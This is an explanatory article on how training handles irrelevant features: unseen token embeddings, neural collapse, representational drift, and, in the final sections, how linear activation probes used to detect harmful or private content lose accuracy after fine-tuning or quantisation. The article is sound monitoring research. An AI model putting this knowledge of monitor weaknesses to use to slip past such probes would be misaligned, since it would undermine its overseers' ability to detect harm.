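None of this affects m, the weight on the unobserved input x₃, because x₃ is 0 in every batch. A real example is the corner pixels of the MNIST digits, which are zero in every image. Beneventano and colleagues prove that, in linear and ReLU networks, weights on such inputs vanish only with weight decay, which multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. Without weight decay, if m starts at 2 it stays at 2, and the network's response to a digit with a mark in the corner depends partly on its random initial weights.

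Language models have similar unobserved inputs, because their vocabularies include tokens that never appear in the training text. The input embedding of such a token gets no gradient from its use as an input. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined these embeddings in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B. Weight decay alone should multiply their length by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, or by roughly e⁻²⁶ over the whole run. They found 251 embeddings with lengths close to zero, none for a token that occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Of these, 250 had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², as the formula predicts. The embeddings of tokens that did occur in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

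Weight decay is slow even for a weight with no gradient. At OLMoE's highest learning rate, such a weight takes about 17,000 steps to halve.

This shrinkage doesn't happen in many models. Some use the same vector to read a token and to predict it, so training keeps changing an unseen token's vector by lowering that token's predicted probability at every step. None of the 101 models of this kind that Liu and colleagues surveyed had near-zero embeddings for tokens that ordinary text can produce, compared with 67 of the 190 models with separate vectors. The shared vectors still don't reflect what the unseen tokens mean, because training has only taught the model not to predict them. Some developers instead switch off weight decay for embeddings, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, because small embeddings led to large gradients. If the model has separate input embeddings, an unseen token's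 embedding then stays at its initial value, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) notes.

Weight decay can also shrink a feature without changing what it responds to. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* that if a unit in a two-layer ReLU network is inactive on every training example, weight decay shrinks it exponentially but leaves its direction fixed. If an unfamiliar input activates the unit, the response will be weaker but still determined by the initial weights.

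They also found that the directions of units active in training take a long time to form tight groups. A network with 200 units fitted its four training points by epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the directions of its units were still widely scattered at that point. They had formed tight groups by epoch 80,000. Low loss is therefore poor evidence that weight decay has finished removing what the task does not need.

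Developers of language models don't usually choose the strength of weight decay to remove irrelevant features. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that when a language model sees its data only about once, weight decay works like a change in the learning rate and lowers the training loss, rather than acting as a regulariser (something that keeps a model simple to prevent overfitting). This is compatible with the vanishing embeddings in OLMoE, because the embeddings of tokens that never occur as inputs don't affect the training loss.

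### What image classifiers do with features they do not need

The theory describes individual weights, but interpretability researchers usually want to know about whole features such as colour. Hermann and Lampinen started this line of research with an experiment on two sets of pictures. One set showed the coloured, textured shapes described earlier. In the other, many copies of a small letter formed a large one, and each network had to name either the large letter or the small one.

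Even in an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified the large or small letter more than 60 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent by chance. Training made the property that the network had to name easier to decode, unless the probes already decoded it perfectly. It only partly suppressed the other properties, such as colour in the shape classifier, and these became less decodable from one layer to the next.

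Suppression may be only partial because the network needs some of the information for intermediate steps. For example, a network that finds outlines by colour contrast cannot ignore colour in its first layer. Training may also have been too short for further removal. Hermann and Lampinen trained for 90 epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, whereas the slow removal that Beneventano and colleagues describe happens after the network has fitted the data. Hermann and Lampinen also used weight decay, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of small batches.

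Trained networks favoured features that were easy to decode before training. Probes on an untrained network decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. When two properties predicted the label equally well, trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. So training can suppress a feature that would have been useful if another feature already predicts the label.

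A network can even rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits containing two features that could predict the label. The easy feature was a linear function of half the digits, and the hard one required computing an exclusive-or on the other half. When the easy feature predicted the label correctly 80 per cent of the time and the hard one 90 per cent, the networks relied more on the easy one. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. But they could recover a single input digit with about 80 per cent accuracy even when the feature it belonged to was useless for predicting the label.

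This suggests that features close to the raw input can survive because random weights pass much of the input along and training does not fully remove it. But features that take several steps to compute exist only if training builds them, so a network is unlikely to have one that training never rewarded.

### Strength and order of learning

A probe's success does not show how prominent a feature is in the activations, and prominence depends on more than the feature's usefulness. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several independent features at once, so that each had the same role. They measured a feature's prominence as the share of variance in the activations that its value explains.

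As in the two-property network described earlier, features that were simple to compute were usually stronger than complex ones that the network output equally well. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples also ended up weaker than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

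The order in which networks learn features explains part of the difference. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. It disappeared only when they also counted the variance from all the input patterns that determine the hard feature, since a network can represent the parts of a complex feature in many ways. Two networks that behave the same can therefore represent a feature with different strengths if they learned it at different times.

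The bias towards simple features has exceptions. ResNets that named colour, shape and texture represented shape most strongly, although shape was the hardest to learn. Small networks slightly favoured hard features when trained with both the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random units.

These networks used every feature the researchers measured, so the experiments do not show what happens to unused features. They do show that a feature's size is a poor measure of whether training is removing it. In one network, the researchers could change the output for either of two features by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, and the weaker feature needed a smaller shift.

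### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme case of discarding irrelevant features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured it in 480 image classifiers trained on seven datasets. The total variation in the last layer is the sum of the variation between classes and the variation within them:

Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W

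As training continued, the within-class part Σ_W, which in a shape classifier includes the differences between red and blue triangles, shrank towards zero.

Collapse depends on weight decay and on the optimizer. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared about 3,900 training runs and found no collapse in practical training without weight decay. Collapse appeared with Adam when weight decay was part of the gradient that Adam rescales, but not with AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately. This matters for language models because developers commonly train them with AdamW.

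But a network can discard most of the variation within classes without meeting the full definition of neural collapse. Zhao and colleagues' proof that AdamW does not lead to collapse concerns only the regular arrangement of the classes and output weights. On a dataset of clothing images, the measure of within-class variation fell by 99.5 per cent during training with Adam and by 97.2 per cent with AdamW.

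Even the little variation that remains can carry a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the pair. The activations formed ten clusters early in training and later collapsed into five. Yet even after 1,000 epochs, each of the five still contained two small subclusters, one for each original class. The researchers found these subclusters without using the original labels, then fitted a linear probe to them. The probe identified the ten classes in new images with 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as ordinary training on all ten labels.

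Training did not require the network to separate cats from ships, so this is good evidence that an irrelevant feature can survive strong pressure to collapse. It also shows that decodability alone can be misleading, since a probe can magnify differences that are tiny compared with the rest of the activations.

Language models don't collapse in this way. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped each model's activations by the token that came next. Variation within these groups made up 79 to 91 per cent of the total variation in 13 of 14 models, and 69 per cent in the other. The likely alternative to "bank" may be "shore" after one text and "lender" after another, so the activations must differ for the model to give the alternatives the right probabilities. Abrahao proves, for categories of two tokens, that some variation must remain whenever the choice between them depends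 on context.

Much of the variation within these groups is therefore useful for prediction. An image classifier, by contrast, only has to predict the label, so all variation within a class is irrelevant to its task. The lack of collapse in language models is not evidence that they preserve irrelevant features.

### Labels that a model came to depend on

A feature can also become redundant when training gives the model a second source of the same information. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) created this situation in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They set aside 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream as labels for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A label was meant to be active when the model needed that topic to write its answer.

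Ye and Cui trained the model in two stages on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. In the first stage, they inserted the correct labels into every layer so that the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped inserting the labels and added a loss that trained the model to produce them itself. They call the labels inert because this loss only required the model to produce them, not to use them.

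The model came to use the labels anyway. When the researchers asked it for a funny story and forced the labels for dogs, animals and programming to be active, it wrote about a dog learning to code. When they forced the animal label on and the dog label off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel.

They also fitted probes to the other 3,056 dimensions in layer 10 to test whether the model still encoded the topics there. The table compares these probes with probes on all 3,072 dimensions of the original model.

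| Topic | Original model | After training, without the 16 label dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no label) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points for the labelled topics and by 1.6 for finance. Ye and Cui attribute this to limited space in the residual stream. Once the labels supply a feature, they argue, a second copy takes up dimensions that the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it. Setting aside more dimensions made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that this space is valuable.

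However, training did constrain how the model used the labels. In the first stage, they indicated the topic of the text that followed, which helps to predict its words, so the ordinary next-token loss rewarded the model for reading them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model will use reliable information than that it will start to use irrelevant information.

The evidence that the older encodings faded is also somewhat weaker than the table suggests. Ye and Cui compared the trained model with the original one, not with a model trained on the same texts without labels. Some of the drop could therefore come from training on texts built around the five labelled topics, and the finance comparison would not detect this. The probes still did fairly well after training, so at most part of the redundant information was lost.

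### When the loss is sensitive to a concept

Ideally, researchers could measure how strongly the loss acts on a feature at each point in training, then check whether the feature survives once the loss stops acting on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called Concept Energy that makes this partly possible.

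It starts from a linear probe for a concept, such as a word's part of speech. The probe's weights define a small set of directions in the residual stream, the concept subspace. For many positions in ordinary text, the researchers then compute g, the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. Let G be the average of ggᵀ over these positions, and let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept subspace. The share of the squared gradient that lies in the subspace is

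π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A random subspace with r of the residual stream's d dimensions would have an average share of r/d. Optimization Engagement (OE) measures how far the concept exceeds this:

OE = log₂(π / (r/d))

Probes can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. The researchers therefore fit a second probe to random labels, one for each word, and subtract its score:

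Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control)

For example, suppose a concept subspace has 10 of 1,000 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would have 1 per cent of the squared gradient. If the concept subspace has 8 per cent, its OE is 3. If a control subspace of the same size has 2 per cent, its OE is 1. The Concept Energy is the difference, 2, which means that the concept subspace's share is four times the control's.

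Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. In the larger model, Concept Energy for the seven concepts related to grammar and meaning mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000. It then declined for six of the seven, while the probes generally kept improving or levelled off. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

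The order of events depends on how they are defined. When the researchers used the point at which a concept had accumulated half of its total positive energy, that point came before the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. About 45 per cent of the single-layer curves had more than one peak. Measures of word and word-sequence frequency mostly rose again late in training.

Abrahao found a similar early peak in the activations of the Pythia models. Differences between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21 per cent of the variance in the first thousand steps, then fell to 5 to 7 per cent, and partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Early training seems to sort tokens into these categories.

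Concept Energy does not show that the loss has stopped maintaining concepts, so it cannot show that they persist without that maintenance. After step 64, it was positive in 90 per cent of measurements in Pythia-1B and 87 per cent in Pythia-410M. Concepts that peaked early and then declined still had a larger share of the gradient than their controls. A concept's share can also fall because the loss has become more sensitive to other directions, while its sensitivity to the concept stays the same.

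The measure also captures only the direct route by which training can shape a feature, because it uses the gradient of the loss at a position with respect to the activations at the same position. It leaves out the other two routes that Rofin and colleagues showed, pre-caching and circuit sharing, either of which might still keep a part-of-speech feature accurate when its Concept Energy is low.

High Concept Energy is ambiguous too. Because G averages ggᵀ, gradients that push a feature in opposite directions on different examples add up instead of cancelling. A feature can therefore have high Concept Energy, since the loss is sensitive to it, even if training makes no overall change to it. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept.

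A feature that persists without training pressure would not be surprising, since weight decay is slow and nothing else changes a weight that gets no gradient. The weights that compute a concept in a language model usually serve other features as well, so training may preserve those weights for the other features or change them in ways that alter the concept. Wang and colleagues fitted a new probe at every point in training, so their results show that the concepts remained decodable but not that they stayed in the same directions.

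## How representations drift while performance stays constant

A feature can remain decodable throughout training even though the direction that encodes it changes. Representational drift is a gradual change in a network's activations for the same inputs while its performance stays constant. Learning and forgetting also change activations, but they make performance better or worse. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes drift, which accumulates, from fluctuation around a fixed point, where activations keep returning to the same average.

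Suppose we keep training the shape classifier after its accuracy has levelled off, and record its activations for the same red triangle every 1,000 steps. If the activations only fluctuate, the hundredth recording will resemble the first about as closely as the second does. If they drift, recordings will resemble each other less the further apart they are, even though the classifier still classifies the shape correctly.

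### Drift in animal brains

Neuroscientists found drift by recording the same neurons for weeks. Much of their work concerns place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each place cell is active mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* recounts a 2013 study that recorded these cells in mice returning to the same maze over several weeks. Some cells responded consistently, but the overall group of active cells kept changing. This challenged the decades-old assumption that place cells form a stable map.

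*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) tested how long a classifier trained on neural activity stays accurate. The researchers recorded neurons in a part of the mouse brain that processes smells, and trained a linear classifier to identify odours from the activity just after the first sniff. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent on the first day to 33 per cent 32 days later, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Classifiers trained and tested on the same day were only modestly less accurate by the end of the month, so the neurons still distinguished the odours.

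In another experiment, mice learned to associate an odour with an electric shock. They continued to retreat from the odour even though the neurons' responses to it changed about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. The mice may have used another brain region to recognise the odour, so the experiment does not show that the rest of the brain can adjust as these neurons' responses change.

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behaviour. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that running and arousal can alter activity across many brain regions, including some that do not respond reliably to the images in the experiment. But *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to control what mice experienced, and found that differences in environment or behaviour had no detectable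 effect on the rate of drift. Drift also isn't universal. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite very stable responses in bats that fly fixed routes and in songbirds singing a well-practised song.

### Why nothing holds the weights in place

Once a network has learned its task, its weights stay close to the solution manifold, the set of weight settings that all have the same minimal loss. The gradient averaged over all the data is close to zero there, but the gradient on the few examples that SGD uses at each step usually is not. Each step therefore moves the weights slightly in a partly random direction.

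If a step moves the weights off the manifold, the loss rises and later steps tend to push them back. If a step moves them along the manifold, the loss stays the same, so nothing pushes them back. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, writes this as

across the manifold: dθ_N = −H(θ_N − θ̃)dt + √η C_N dB

along the manifold: dθ_T = √η C_T dB′

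Here θ_N and θ_T are the parts of the weights perpendicular and parallel to the manifold, θ̃ is a nearby point on it, and η is the learning rate. dB and dB′ are random steps that average to zero, and C_N and C_T set the strength of the sampling noise. H is the curvature of the loss, so −H(θ_N − θ̃) pulls the weights back more strongly the further they are from the manifold.

The equation for movement along the manifold has no such term. The random steps form a random walk, so the typical distance from the starting point doubles each time the number of steps quadruples.

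### How ignored inputs rotate a representation

One might expect only inputs that matter to the task to move a network's representation of them. Pashakhanloo shows that inputs the network ignores can do so too. The simplest case is Oja's network, a single layer of weights W that turns an input x into a shorter list of outputs, y = Wx. After each input, Oja's rule changes the weights by

ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ

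Wᵀy reconstructs the input from the outputs, so the weight from an input to an output changes by η times the output times the error in reconstructing that input. With training, the outputs come to represent the directions in which the inputs vary most and to suppress the other directions, which Pashakhanloo calls task-irrelevant. The rule does not determine which output represents which direction, so rotating all the outputs together gives an equally good solution.

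A network with three inputs and two outputs shows how drift arises. Let a and b be independent inputs with variance 1, and let c be a third independent input with a smaller variance λ. One solution is y₁ = a and y₂ = b. The network then reconstructs a and b perfectly but reconstructs c as 0, so the only error is c.

The rule changes the weight ρ that connects c to y₁ by ηac. This change averages zero over many inputs but is rarely zero for any one input, so ρ fluctuates around 0. The rule shrinks ρ by a fraction η(1 − λ) per step on average, while the random changes have variance η²λ. The two effects balance when the variance of ρ is ηλ/(2(1 − λ)).

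While ρ is not 0, y₁ = a + ρc, so the reconstruction of a is wrong by ρc. This error makes the rule change the weights from a to both outputs. The weight from a to y₂ changes by −ηρbc, so y₂, which represented only b, now responds slightly to a.

Half of that change rotates the two outputs by an angle of size ηρbc/2. Later steps reverse the other half, but not the rotation, because the rotated outputs are also a solution. Inputs that contain c still change the network's weights, even though the network ignores c on average.

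Pashakhanloo measures drift by a diffusion rate, which is half the average squared angle of rotation per step. Here the fluctuations in ρ contribute

½ × (η²/4) × ηλ/(2(1 − λ)) × λ = η³λ²/(16(1 − λ))

The weight from c to y₂ contributes the same amount. In a larger network, each irrelevant direction adds its own contribution. The general formula for the rate at which two representations r and s rotate towards or away from each other is

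D_rs = (η³/16) Σ λ_ν² [λ_r/(1 − λ_ν/λ_r) + λ_s/(1 − λ_ν/λ_s)]

where λ_r and λ_s are the variances of the two relevant directions, and the sum runs over the irrelevant directions, with variances λ_ν.

With 20 irrelevant directions and relevant variances of 1, for example, the rate is 1.25η³ if each irrelevant variance is 0.5:

(η³/16) × 20 × 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1.25η³

If each irrelevant variance is 0.1, the rate is about 0.028η³. A fivefold reduction in variance therefore makes drift 45 times slower.

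In a network with 30 outputs, each representation can rotate towards 29 others, so its total rate of rotation is 29 times the rate towards any one of them. At a learning rate of 0.025, the formula implies that the average cosine similarity between a representation and its original position falls to 37 per cent after roughly 1,800 steps if the irrelevant variance is 0.5, and after roughly 79,000 steps if it is 0.1.

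The learning rate η has an even larger effect, because the diffusion rate is proportional to η³. One factor of η comes from the variance of ρ and the other two from squaring the angle of rotation. A learning rate ten times lower therefore makes drift a thousand times slower per step.

This mechanism requires relevant and irrelevant inputs to occur together. At the solution, an input that contains only c, or only a and b, leaves the weights unchanged. The theory therefore doesn't predict what happens when irrelevant inputs appear in a separate setting. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe an experiment in which the representation of a familiar environment drifted more slowly in mice that also explored new ones.

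### Drift in other networks

Pashakhanloo derived similar results for other linear networks. The Similarity Matching network does the same task as Oja's network but uses a more biologically plausible learning rule. The autoencoder compresses its inputs into p hidden units and reconstructs them. The supervised network learns a linear task that depends on k input dimensions, and uses weight decay of strength γ. The table gives the total drift rate of one representation for n input dimensions, relevant variances of 1 and a small irrelevant variance λ.

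| Network | Approximate drift rate |
|---|---|
| Oja's network or Similarity Matching, with m outputs | (η³λ²/8)(m − 1)(n − m) |
| Autoencoder, with p hidden units | (η³λ²/32)(p − 1)(n − p) |
| Supervised two-layer network | (η³γ⁴/16)(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2) |

The supervised network drifts even without irrelevant inputs. If the task depends on three dimensions, the last bracket equals 5 when λ is 0, and it takes 100 irrelevant dimensions with a variance of 0.1 to double it. But the drift disappears without weight decay, because the network can then fit every example exactly and no example produces a gradient. Sampling noise causes drift only if training leaves some error on individual examples.

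The formulas for Oja's network and the autoencoder suggest that drift is fastest at an intermediate number of outputs or hidden units. Adding more gives the representation more directions in which to rotate, but leaves fewer input dimensions that the network ignores. To test this, Pashakhanloo reduced the MNIST digits to 20 dimensions and varied the size of the representation. As the representation grew, drift sped up and then slowed, reaching zero at 20 dimensions.

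Other kinds of noise produce different patterns of drift. When Pashakhanloo added strong random noise directly to the weights of Oja's network, drift kept getting faster as the number of outputs grew. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compared several kinds of noise in convolutional networks and found that dropout produced drift most like that in the mouse visual cortex.

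The derivations cover only linear networks, but a nonlinear simulation gave similar results. Pashakhanloo trained a network to output a position on a ring from two relevant inputs and six irrelevant ones. Each hidden unit came to respond to one part of the ring, much like a place cell. With further training, the units shifted to different parts, while the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. The representation changed faster when the irrelevant inputs were noisier.

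Drift can also depend on how often the network sees an input. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) trained a linear autoencoder on random inputs mixed with one stimulus that appeared repeatedly. The representation of the repeated stimulus drifted more slowly than those of the other stimuli. If the repeated stimulus makes up half of the training inputs, their formula for large networks gives it about 46 per cent of the others' drift rate.

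Schoonover and colleagues found something similar in mice. Neural responses to odours the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted by 0.9 degrees. When daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted by 1.0 degree a day, about as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones.

In the mice, daily exposure slowed the drift of familiar odours and left the rate for unfamiliar ones about the same. The model doesn't fully explain this. According to its formulas, showing one stimulus more often makes every stimulus drift faster per training step, though the repeated stimulus speeds up less than the others.

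### When drift has a direction

In Oja's network, every solution is a rotation of every other, and the learning rule pulls the weights back equally strongly around each one, so they drift in no particular direction. Other solution manifolds are less uniform, and noise can push the weights steadily towards one part of the manifold.

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with a loss that depends on two weights. If we call the weights k and c, the loss is

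L = (kc)²

Every point with c = 0 is a solution, whatever the value of k. If noise moves c to a small value ε, the next gradient step changes c by −2ηk²ε and k by −2ηkε². The change in c moves the weights back towards the manifold of solutions, and the change in k moves them along it. k always moves towards 0, because ε² is positive whichever way the noise pushed c.

For example, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, c changes by −0.2η and k by −0.02η. The change in k is smaller but accumulates, and as k shrinks, noise in c affects the loss less. Apart from a constant factor, this loss is the same as the one the irrelevant input x₂ produced in the three-input network, where c was the weight from the hidden unit to the output. The shrinkage that Beneventano and colleagues found when c keeps fluctuating is therefore an example of directed drift.

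Ratzon and colleagues studied how directed drift changes a representation by simulating an agent moving along a corridor and training a network to predict what the agent would see next. They added random noise to each weight update. The loss soon levelled off, but over a much longer period, many hidden units stopped responding to any input, and the rest became more specific to particular positions. The network drifted towards this sparser representation because an inactive ReLU unit stays inactive when its weights change slightly, so having more inactive units makes the network less sensitive to noise.

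They ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. Almost all showed rapid learning followed by slow, directed drift. Gradient descent without noise produced no further change once the network had learned the task. When the noise was in the labels instead of the weight updates, fewer units became completely inactive, but units still responded to fewer inputs.

Sparsification eventually stopped, and drift was then mainly a random walk. Units kept changing what they responded to, but the proportion of active units stayed the same. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that many animal experiments have found only this later drift because the animals already knew the environment well when recording began.

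They looked for the earlier, directed drift in four sets of recordings from the rodent hippocampus, spanning 200 minutes to 11 days. In three of the experiments, the animals began in a new environment. In all four, the number or proportion of active place cells or other active neurons fell, while the average cell carried more information about the animal's position. In a fifth dataset, from mice that had already spent six to nine days in the environment, both measures were stable.

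This pattern fits the theory but is not conclusive. Ratzon and colleagues chose the four datasets because they believed the animals had less time to become familiar with the environment than animals in other studies. The experiments also measured activity in different ways, and the animals may still have been learning or changing their behaviour.

The direction of drift may also help identify its cause. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* points out that drift caused only by random changes in synapses should resemble a random walk. If experience causes the drift, its direction may reflect what the animal has experienced.

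### What a fixed reading loses

Suppose we fit a probe to read a from the output y₁ in the small Oja network, then freeze the probe. If the outputs rotate by 60 degrees, y₁ becomes 0.5a + 0.87b, so the probe's reading depends more on b than on a. A new probe fitted to both outputs could still recover a exactly.

In a network with several layers, training prevents the same problem by adjusting the later weights along with the representation. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, tested what happens without this adjustment. In one network, training continued to adjust all the weights while noise moved them. In another, the output weights stayed fixed while the hidden weights changed at random. The first network still performed well on new data, but the second became much worse.

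A frozen probe is like those fixed output weights, because training does not adjust it as the representation moves. But in the network that failed, training had also stopped constraining the hidden weights, so some of its errors may have come from lost information, which a new probe could not recover.

Rotation also preserves the distances between representations. If drift were only rotation, researchers could still tell which inputs the network represents similarly, even after their probes had stopped working. Brain recordings give mixed evidence on whether drift preserves these distances. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) found that responses to natural scenes drifted over many months, but the dissimilarities between those responses did not change. Schoonover and colleagues found that the relationships between responses to different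 odours also changed, and after a month differed from the original ones almost as much as if the odour labels had been shuffled.

Artificial networks that learn a series of tasks seem to preserve these relationships fairly well. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in turn, replaying examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95 per cent or higher. But for one task, the network's activity 17 tasks later had a correlation of only 0.59 with its original activity. In image classifiers trained with replay, the similarities between activations for different pictures were much more stable than the activations themselves. Later layers drifted faster than earlier ones.

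Preventing drift can make new learning harder. When Si and Qin added a penalty that kept the representation of the first task in place, their classifiers still performed that task well but were less accurate on new ones. The penalty may also have restricted other useful changes, so this result does not prove that drift itself helps learning. *Stability through plasticity* addresses this by modelling drift separately from learning, as random movement in weight dimensions that do not affect the required outputs. It suggests that this movement can reduce interference between memories by making their representations less similar.

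In these examples, training usually preserves the information because the task still requires it. The task does not require an unconstrained feature, so training need not preserve it. In the three-input network, directed drift can shrink k steadily, and random noise in the weights can change both k and m. Refitting a probe can correct for a rotation, but not for a k of 0 or for a change in m that cannot be detected from the training data.

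### How far the theory applies to language models

The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed, so this kind of drift cannot make a probe inaccurate unless someone fine-tunes the model. During training, however, a probe fitted at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) may be inaccurate on a later one.

We cannot tell from the theory how quickly this happens. It assumes that training continues indefinitely on data from a fixed distribution after performance has stopped improving. Developers often stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so changes between checkpoints can reflect both learning and drift. They also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which should make drift much slower if something like the cubic relationship holds.

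Representations can rotate less freely in language models than in linear networks. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating a ReLU layer's activations usually changes the output in a way that the next layer's weights cannot undo. The residual stream can rotate more freely because layers mostly read from it and write to it through weight matrices, which can adjust to the rotation. Features there could therefore change direction without changing the model's predictions, although normalisation (rescaling the activations) can restrict this.

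The source of the noise probably carries over to language models. The next token is rarely certain, so individual examples still produce gradients even when the model's probabilities are as good as possible. Because features share weights, the updates can move a feature even if the current prediction does not depend on it. Comparing the old probe with a newly fitted one at a later checkpoint can show whether the feature has moved.

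## Whether feature readings survive fine-tuning and long conversations

A company that runs a language model can use probes to detect harmful requests, private data or false statements. Probes need little extra compute because they use activations that the model already computes. But the company will probably fine-tune or replace the model at some point, and any probe it keeps from the old version will then run on activations it wasn't fitted to.

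### Old probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much accuracy these probes lose when a model is updated. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties to two models already trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory to run. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

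The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example, such as a harmful request, higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Quantisation lowered AUC only slightly, with median losses between 0.002 and 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by a median of about 0.04, or 0.06 when the model was quantised first. Depending on the kind of fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. In 14 per cent of cases it ended below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable.

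The losses also depended on the property. The table covers all twelve updates, including quantisation.

| Probe | What it separates | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Text with and without personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | Matched high- and low-stakes requests | 21.0% | 4.0% |
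| Refusal-compliance | Unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Privacy probes started with a median AUC of only 0.85, against 0.95 or more for the others, so a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that these probes read. But refusal-compliance probes stayed comparatively stable even when the fine-tuning data concerned refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't always harm the related probe.

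In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. So most of the information was still in the models, but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones. If φ′(x) is the new activation for a prompt x and h is the frozen probe, the repaired reading is h(Aφ′(x)). Of the 216 cases Duan tested, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all 111. A probe had to regain only half of its lost AUC to count as repaired, but the actual recovery was much better. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on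 comparing the two models on the same prompts.

The map can correct only differences that appear on the prompts used to fit it. The method also requires a copy of the old model, and Duan tested it on only two small models.

### When the ranking is right and the threshold is wrong

A probe that raises alarms needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, but AUC measures only the ranking. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful ones score 3 on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of the harmless requests and 75 per cent of the harmful ones.

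Suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score. The requests stay in the same order, so AUC does not change, but at the same threshold the probe flags 15 per cent of the harmless requests. If the update instead subtracts 1.3, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe flags only 26 per cent of the harmful requests.

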